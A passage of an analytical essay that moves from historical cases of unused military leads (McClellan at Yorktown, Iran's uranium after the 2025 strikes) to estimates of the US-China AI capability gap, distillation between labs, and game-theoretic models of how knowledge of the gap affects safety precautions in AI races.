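At Yorktown the Confederate commander, John Magruder, marched the same troops back and forth to make them look more numerous. McClellan decided on a siege, asked for reinforcements and spent a month bringing up heavy guns. President Lincoln warned him on 9 April that "By delay the enemy will relatively gain upon you," because the Confederates could add troops and fortifications faster than McClellan could add troops. Joseph Johnston, who took over the Confederate command during the siege, told Robert E. Lee that "No one but McClellan could have hesitated to attack." By the end, McClellan's army had doubled but the Confederate one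 had roughly quadrupled, so his advantage had fallen from about 4:1 to 2:1. The Confederates slipped away just before he was ready to open fire.

In October 1861 Allan Pinkerton, the detective who ran McClellan's intelligence service, put the Confederates in Virginia at 98,400. McClellan told the government that he faced 150,000, about 50% more. Historians often blame Pinkerton for McClellan's estimates, but better intelligence would not have helped much if McClellan raised the figures by that much himself.

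McClellan did get good intelligence once. On 13 September 1862 Union soldiers found a copy of Lee's orders, which showed that Lee had divided his army into several parts. McClellan waited about 18 hours before moving most of his troops, which gave Lee time to reunite his army. At Antietam on 17 September, McClellan kept a large part of his army out of the battle to guard against reserves that Lee did not have. Lee escaped to Virginia. Lincoln dismissed McClellan in November, and the war went on until 1865.

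McClellan had some reasons for caution. Lincoln had held back a corps of more than 30,000 men to protect Washington, and attacks on entrenched troops often failed in this war. But neither explains why his estimates of the enemy's strength were two or three times too high. Waiting also achieved neither of the things that could have justified it. He did not learn the enemy's strength, and at Yorktown the enemy's army grew faster than his.

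### Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Israel had damaged much of Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran's nuclear sites at less risk than before, but Iran could rebuild its defences or move its nuclear work deeper underground.

They also knew a good deal about the programme, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were still visiting Iran's main declared plants. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the search for the uranium, explains that it would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, but that having it does not prove Iran intends to build any. American intelligence agencies had concluded in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb. Benjamin Netanyahu,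 Israel's prime minister, said Iran could have one within a year, perhaps within months.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. On 12 June, Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June. According to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

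The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. A leaked American intelligence report put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated about two years. But nobody outside Iran can say what happened to the uranium. Satellite images showed a truck taking 18 containers into the tunnels at Isfahan on 9 June, four days before the bombing. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, says his agency's best estimate is that much of the most highly enriched uranium is there, but inspectors have not been able to check.

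The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war. Iran has since made the uranium harder to reach by collapsing tunnels and mining the approaches, according to a CNN report relayed in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). American intelligence sources told CNN that this could also help Iran claim that it cannot reach the uranium itself. In July, *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site* (Crissy, 2026) described repairs and stronger defences at Taleghan 2, a site that researchers link to earlier weapons work.

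Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. At an IAEA meeting in November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that the attacks themselves had caused the agency to lose track of the material (Mehr News, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). According to the Iranian outlet ABNA24, Tehran also fears the United States would use inspectors' findings to choose new targets (*War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*). As in the model of Jelnov and colleagues, the refusal is weak evidence of what Iran is doing, because a government that only feared being bombed again might refuse too.

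The attackers reduced Iran's capabilities but were left knowing less about them. Before June 2025 they were unsure mainly about Iran's intentions, and afterwards they were also unsure how much highly enriched uranium it had and where it was. The pressure for another attack has continued, as Debs and Monteiro's model would suggest. On 4 December 2026, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* quoted President Trump saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. The Associated Press had reported that Netanyahu came close to ordering strikes but held off because he lacked American support. His office denied this.

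### What such cases can show

Historians write far more about wars than about leads that nobody used. Suppose 50 governments feared a rising rival as Germany's did in 1914, and only five went to war. Anyone who studied just those five wars would find the fear every time and might conclude that it leads to war, even though it did not in the other 45 cases. Levy mentions one lesser-known unused lead, the American lead over China before China built its own bomb. Levy also knows of no war that the preventive motive alone would have been enough to cause.

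Famous cases may also make using a lead look worse than it is. Acting on a temporary lead worked, at least for a while, for northern Maori tribes in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. They got muskets from European traders before their southern neighbours did, and Bas and Coe argue that they attacked partly because they expected the others to get muskets soon. Some came to dominate whole regions, and they killed, enslaved or drove out many of their neighbours. By some estimates the wars reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter.

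We can only guess what would have happened if the holders of these leads had chosen differently, but some guesses have better evidence behind them. Confederate records make it fairly safe to say that McClellan could have broken through at Yorktown in early April. The results of an American attack on the Soviet Union in 1948 are much harder to estimate. The Cold War's end without a nuclear war does not prove that Truman chose well, because he might have taken a large risk and been lucky.

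It is also easier to see in hindsight that a leader waited too long than that it attacked unnecessarily. A leader that waits usually finds out how strong its rival became, as the United States did in 1949. An attack changes the rival, so nobody can observe what it would have become, and Germany's generals could go on believing that Russia would have overwhelmed them by 1917. Iraq in 2003 was an exception because the invaders could search the country afterwards.

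## How far ahead are the leading AI developers, and who can tell?

American officials in 1949 had no way to inspect the Soviet bomb programme. AI developers are easier to compare because they sell or publish most of their models, which outsiders can then test. Even so, estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 ranged from almost nothing to nine months.

### Months, points and percentages

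The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models as open-weight, so China has probably been closer to the frontier in 2026 than it has been on average since 2023, although this comparison is not between countries. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, found a similar change on cyber tasks. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, it judged Chinese models such as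 GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

A gap in months depends on how the analyst converts scores into time. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to a gap of 8 points. But Epoch AI also found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right, because companies improve their models in jumps. Suppose the best American model scores 150 from January and 158 from June. A Chinese model that scores 150 in July is six months behind, because an American model first reached that score in January. If it scored 151, it would be one month behind, because no American model scored that high until June.

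Percentages are even harder to interpret. In October, China Daily reported a gap of 3 percent. That matches a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* traces to a single test, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. If those scores are percentages of a perfect result, DeepSeek's model fell short by about 14 percent more than Anthropic's, which makes the gap look larger. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. That is a gap of 28 percent, but it doesn't show that the lead grew ninefold in two months. American companies had released better models, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models did worse.

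Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went furthest, declaring the gap between the US and China "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. It put Anthropic's top model only 2.7 percent ahead in March and found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. On Epoch's index, however, China has never led. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* describes the near-tie as a measure of which of two answers users prefer, and this may explain the disagreement. Both models can answer most everyday questions well, so users' preferences are weak evidence about the hardest tasks.

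A single release can also swing opinion. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Four months later, Tom's Hardware reported a gap of up to nine months. It seems more likely that the Axios headline was wrong than that the lead vanished and came back within four months.

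### Models that outsiders have not tested

Almost all these estimates count from the date of public release, which may be later than when the company first had the model. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate, though the two months are one writer's personal estimate. Because nearly all the published figures share this reliance on release dates, their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

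A developer has the same difficulty with its competitors. Once a competitor releases a model, the developer can test it and, if the weights are public, examine its internals. Before the release, it has only indirect clues, such as chip purchases, job advertisements and gossip. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when researchers talk, change employers or reconstruct a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies followed with their own, since they now knew it could be done.

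These clues are much better evidence of which methods work than of how good the next model will be. A developer might hear that a competitor is training a very large model without learning whether the training went well, or whether the finished model has been in use inside the company for months. The developer can safely assume only that the competitor is at least as capable as its best public model.

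The American government can probably see more than any one company. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a de facto White House system for approving the most advanced models before release. Officials who run such a system can compare unreleased American models, but they have no such access to Chinese ones.

### The lead between American companies

Within the United States, the lead is shorter, and it changed hands at least three times in 2025. OpenAI had the top score on Epoch's index at the start of the year. Google passed it on 31 March with Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI retook the lead 16 days later with o3, and Google passed it again on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro. The table uses Epoch's scores for some of the leading models released by the end of 2025 and converts the gaps into months at 14 points a year.

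| Company | Model | Score | Months behind Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 3.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 7.5 |

Even the order of the top two is uncertain, because Epoch's margins of error overlap. Gemini 3 Pro's score could be as low as 151.5, and GPT-5.2's could be as high as 157.2. The table also shows that only a few companies hold the "American lead". Grok 4, which was five months old by December, scored closer to Alibaba's model than to Google's. By late November 2026, Anthropic had the top public model on Artificial Analysis's index. A company in this position may lose its lead when its competitor next releases a model, and it cannot know when that will be.

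### How much of China's progress depends on America's

The measured gap also doesn't show how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had nobody to follow. ChinaTalk calls the benefit of following "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save energy. A developer a few months behind can copy efficiency methods that the leader has proved, buy specialised training data after the price has fallen, learn from published research, or steal secrets.

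tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, in which they include smuggled chips. Two rivals with the same measured lag could have very different mixtures of the two, and would respond differently if the leader slowed down.

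The best-documented way for a follower to benefit from a leader's work is distillation, or training on another model's outputs. American companies now use more than half their computing power for methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from the successful attempts. A company that distils can copy the resulting skills without repeating all those attempts, as Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains.

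In its first detailed report, which Toner (2026) summarised in US Senate testimony, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* had argued that start-ups depend on distillation more than large technology companies, which have their own user data, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large ones. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of more than 151 million exchanges in three months, so Alibaba evidently still wanted Claude's data despite having its own.

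### From sixteen times the chips to thirteen months

The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how much distillation narrows the American lead. By ChinaTalk's account, it starts from an estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead in half, to about 6.5 months.

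A ratio of 16 is four doublings of computing power, so the estimate implies that each doubling adds 3.25 months to the lead. At that rate, distillation is equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours likens it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Computing power alone would produce a lead of just under ten months if the true ratio were 8, and just over 16 months if it were 32.

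Converting a lead in computing power into months is also open to dispute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves every 2 to 2.9 months, depending on how the data are combined. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power needs four halvings to reach the leader's current level, which would take 8 to 12 months even if it bought no more chips. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objected that the estimate depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used an unusually large amount of computing power for what they achieved. Without those models, the halving time would be longer, and so would the lead implied by having 16 times the chips.

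The figure for distillation rests on weaker evidence. ChinaTalk calls that evidence useful but scarce, citing DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model as an example. In one such experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The gain was large, but DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' reasoning. The model being trained was also small, and mathematics is unusually easy to check. Such a result can't show how many months a company gains by copying part of a competitor's output to improve a model already close to the frontier.

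People who train models disagree about how much distillation helps. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at the AI company Zyphra that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the three companies in Anthropic's first report had used Claude for and judged the impact very mixed. Most of the figures on how much copying occurs come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants the US government to tighten chip controls on them. The figures may be right, but outsiders have little to check them against.

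The estimates get only weak support from the fact that 13 minus 6.5 months is almost exactly the gap that Epoch and others observe. Smuggled chips or better research could explain some of the difference between 13 months and the observed gap, and the match disappears once the models that American companies hold back are counted. ChinaTalk puts the true gap at about nine months and suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5. Together those make more than 15 months, but computing power was supposed to account for 13. Either the United States has other advantages, such as better researchers, or at least one of the estimates is too high.

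Better evidence may be coming, because Chinese companies are losing access to American models. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. In July the founder of ByteDance told staff that the company would stop using distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. If the institute is right, the gap should widen over the following months, and it may already have begun to, since Tom's Hardware puts it at up to nine months. But the US government restricted Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad at about the same time, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Either change could therefore explain a wider gap.

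### Would any gap be large enough?

More precise estimates of the lead might not settle much in Washington. Qian, who found that nobody there could say how large a lead would be enough, argues that the difficulty is more psychological than technical. When tests show China behind, people ask what the tests have missed. They wonder whether China has a secret advantage that will soon speed up its progress, or whether it is so strong in everything else that the United States must keep its edge in the best models.

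Qian finds most of China's supposed advantages weak or irrelevant. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, which undercuts the claim that China is winning back its researchers. Qian also sees little advantage in the extra data China is said to get from surveillance. Developers on both sides do their basic training on much the same internet, where only about 1.1 percent of the content is in Chinese, and recent gains have come increasingly from specialised data that surveillance does not supply. Refuting one such claim rarely ends the worry, because people can raise another.

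Qian is persuasive about the debate, but a worry that no test has ruled out can still be correct. The Chinese government could be running a project that no benchmark covers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found published work on distillation by researchers with ties to the Chinese military. Such papers appear one to two years after the experiments, so they set a minimum for what China can do now but not a maximum.

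A secret project would still need chips, which are harder to hide than research. Each of America's technology giants has a larger stock of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed that China would pool nearly all its computing power by 2027 while American companies barely pooled theirs, and still projected that the United States would have more. But by the Institute for Progress's conversion, a state project that pooled enough chips to quadruple the computing power behind China's best model would halve the 13-month lead, even without copying anything.

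A more immediate problem with average estimates is that a rival's strengths are uneven. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software largely by itself, and that Chinese companies have also copied most in this area. The start-up MiniMax, whose campaign concentrated on this skill, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report. AI research is mostly software work, so a rival that is seven months behind on average could be much closer in the ability that would help it catch up. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

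Both sides of this argument would be easier to judge if they said in advance what would change their minds. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), did so in June 2026 by predicting that China would have a model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. If public tests show no such model by then, that will count against the claim that Chinese companies have nearly caught up. It will be much weaker evidence about a state project, which would have no reason to submit its model for testing.

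## Do AI developers take fewer risks when they know the gap?

A leader that decides alone can only gain from a better estimate of its lead, since it can ignore the estimate. In a race, the rival may also have the estimate and adjust to it, and the leader then has to adjust in turn. In several models of technology races, this makes both sides less careful, so an accurate measure of the gap makes a disaster more likely.

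### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that several later ones extend. Each team starts with a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winner's s, whatever precautions the other teams took. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

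A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and capabilities range from 0 to 4. The leader has a capability of 3.0 and the rival has 2.8. If both teams know this, the leader realizes that the rival could score 2.8 by dropping every precaution. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 percent. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would see that 3.0 is high, expect to win, and take full precautions.

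Knowledge has the opposite effect when a weak leader faces an even weaker rival. A team with a capability of 1.0 that knows nothing about its rival expects to be behind, so it cuts its safety level to 0.5. If it knew that the rival's capability was 0, it would take full precautions. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
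|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of 3.0 and 2.8 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Capabilities of 1.0 and 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Average over all possible races | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When both teams know both capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever the capabilities are less than 1 apart, which happens 44 percent of the time. When each team knows only its own capability, the race is dangerous only if both capabilities are below 2, which happens 25 percent of the time.

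Teams are most careful when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Each thinks it has an even chance of winning, so giving up a little safety risks a prize it may well win anyway. When capabilities range from 0 to 4, the small gain in speed from reducing safety is unlikely to change who wins.

More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the average risks in the table rise to 20, 33 and 45 percent.

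Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but their formulas contain exceptions. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the risk is 56 percent when each of two teams knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both know both. A team that is less afraid of losing cuts fewer corners in a close race, and it still benefits from finding out when the race isn't close.

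### How much a small lead decides

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and let luck play a part. They measure how much a lead matters with a number, m, which they call decisiveness. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

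e^(mk₁) / [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)],

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5, and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

Decisiveness largely determines how dangerous a close race is. If enmity is 1 and both states know the gap, the equations give these chances of disaster:

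| Decisiveness | Equal capabilities | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

When two equal states know they are equal, each sets its safety level at 2/m, or at 1 if m is below 2. When m is low, neither state cuts corners because doing so hardly changes who wins. As m rises above 2, both cut more corners because each fears that the other will get slightly ahead.

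Some risk remains when the gap is large, because the trailing side may win by luck. At a decisiveness of 4, the leader takes full precautions, but the rival takes only about a third of them and wins 22 percent of the time.

Revealing the gap makes states compete less if they find they are far apart and cut more corners if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In their main illustration, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

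The difference may be small even at a high m. With no limit on decisiveness, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases for these values. Public knowledge is then clearly worse only if capabilities vary more widely, as in the example with a range of 0 to 4.

One of the 2013 results still holds after the change. States that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. This is of little use as advice because developers can't unlearn what their own models can do.

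AI developers' knowledge of each other's capabilities is somewhere between private and public, because they can test rivals' released models but not their unreleased ones. The two leading American companies have been much closer to each other in capability than to their Chinese competitors. If the theoretical models are right, better measurement is therefore more likely to make the American companies cut corners against each other than to make American and Chinese developers do so. But nobody knows how many months would count as a large gap, or how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end, which would make openness useful at first but dangerous later.

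In another version of the model, the loser's precautions matter too, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests before either wins. This makes the race riskier, since each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If enmity is 1, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, each state takes half the precautions it would have taken if only the winner's counted, provided those were less than complete. This version seems closer to AI, where several companies train and deploy powerful models at the same time.

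### Missiles, satellites and the bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to build more missiles as if it were losing, although it was in the lead. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had about 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet strength might have prevented the buildup.

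Their own figures make this doubtful. The United States learned how far ahead it was in 1961, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. The risk in the model is also taking fewer precautions with a new technology, which is different from building more missiles.

They use the space race as the example of a close contest in public view. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. But the missile race and the space race were parts of the same rivalry and began at almost the same time, so it is hard to attribute any difference between them to what each side knew.

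The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work and about how long it would take. The United States put 0.4 percent of its GDP into the project by 1944. It carried out the first test in 1945 although some physicists still worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

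Fear of a German bomb can explain only part of the Manhattan Project's risk-taking. Daniel Ellsberg, cited in a note by Emery-Xu and colleagues, says the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A race model predicts more caution once the rival has dropped out.

### When the side behind gambles

In the table of risks by decisiveness, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when m is 2. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines more closely when a state that is behind will take such a gamble. In its model, a state can use a technology now or wait until it knows how to use it more safely, and the state that is behind may catch up.

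If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the rival is not very capable, the rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A shrinking gap then makes a disaster more likely. If they are very hostile and the rival is fairly close, the rival cuts corners because it has a real chance of winning that way. A disaster then becomes less likely if the rival catches up, because it no longer needs to take that risk.

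This complicates the usual case for extending a lead. Suppose a leader restricts exports to a hostile rival that is level with it. The rival may become more reckless if the restrictions leave it slightly behind, or give up if they leave it far behind. A leader that doesn't know how strong its rival is can't tell which effect to expect.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can be partly or wholly self-defeating, because states that had avoided it as too dangerous may start to use it, or may use a more powerful version. This makes it less likely that a leader can reduce the danger simply by giving its safety research to the rival.

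A bargain might work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the rival agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer if each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Both sides would then need a fairly good idea of the gap, even though they might be safer not knowing it in a race without a pact.

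### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a worse disaster won't make developers slow down, whatever they know about the gap. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally no matter who caused it, its size does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that whoever deploys first has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost each side D. If there is no disaster, the first to deploy gains 100 and the other gets nothing. A leader that deploys expects 80 − 0.2D. If it waits and the rival deploys instead, it expects −0.2D, so deploying is better by 80 however large D is.

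If D is 1,000, a leader that deploys expects to lose 120, but it would lose 200 by letting the rival go first. Tan calls the cases where developers deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". This region grows as D rises, because a larger disaster makes deployment worse for both sides without giving either a reason to stop.

The result depends on what the leader expects the rival to do. If the rival would also wait, the leader gets 0 by waiting, which is much better than −120. Tan contrasts this with a paper by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND. In their model, two developers begin in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if the harm from an uncontrolled AI is larger than the advantage of being first, mutual restraint becomes stable. Tan says their model describes the choice before a race begins,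 whereas in Tan's model the race is already under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate.

It is a large assumption that a rival will never stop. In Tan's model, a government that believes this has no reason to stop either, and each government can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Evidence that the rival would wait could change the decision, but more evidence about the size of the disaster could not.

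Tan's proposed remedies treat the two sides differently. If only the side that caused a disaster had to pay for it, the payment would not cancel out. In the example, an extra penalty of more than 400 would stop a leader from deploying first. Tan accepts that nobody could collect it after a disaster that destroyed the court or the company, but replies that a developer can't be sure in advance that a failure would be that large, so the threat would still deter somewhat. The other remedy is to share the prize, which reduces the loss from coming second.

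### When a pause can hold

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligent AI or pause. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. Winning safely is worth 1, and both states lose C if there is a catastrophe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

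Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. With uncertainty (σ) at 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 percent. It still prefers to pause if a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (C above 1.6). With σ at 0.2, racing raises its chance to only 68 percent, and the state prefers to pause if C is above 0.8.

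| | A state keeps pausing if the other pauses | A state pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | C is at least 1.6 | C is at least 8.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | C is at least 0.8 | C is at least 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state will pause or race depending on which it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause.

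In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures luck and equals 1 divided by the decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but one state always wins in their formulas, so σ can't represent the possibility that nobody builds it. Their finding that uncertainty favours a pause is therefore close to the earlier finding that states take more precautions when a small lead has less effect on who wins.

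The last column of the table also shows why Roussel and colleagues disagree with Tan. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses with σ at 0.1, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and it would win safely, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12 percent. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't reduce the danger at all, so the size of the catastrophe, C, cancels out. In Roussel and colleagues' model it doesn't cancel out, and a state will pause alone if C is large enough. Tan's assumption fits a finished system that the rival is about to deploy, while theirs fits an earlier stage, when a careful developer could still finish first.

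They do not model uncertainty about the gap, but they conjecture that it would make a pause easier to sustain. Their formulas support this in at least one case. Suppose σ is 0.1 and one state is ahead by 0.2. If both know which one is ahead, the leader will pause as long as the rival does, but the rival will pause only if C is at least 3.6. If neither knows, both will keep pausing if C is at least 0.7, because the trailing state is less tempted to race when it may be the leader. American and Chinese developers can't easily be this uncertain about who is ahead, because they can all see who has the best public model.

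The value governments put on C is harder to determine. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that concern is rising. These are good evidence that more people take the danger seriously, but they don't show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants in 172 pairs, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately.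 After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

A winner that had made unsafe choices could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if the winner had always played unsafe, and half that if it had played unsafe half the time. The loser faced no such risk.

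People chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90 percent. People's general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict what they did in the race either. A group that the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. The difference is small to moderate (about a third of a standard deviation), and the groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69 percent of the people in the group with a 10 percent maximum risk were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a 60 percent maximum.

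The incentives may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race between two players who always play safe, each expects 59 points, including half of the 100-point prize. If one of them plays unsafe in one round, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that single choice carries only a 10 percent risk of losing everything, so the player expects about 99 points.

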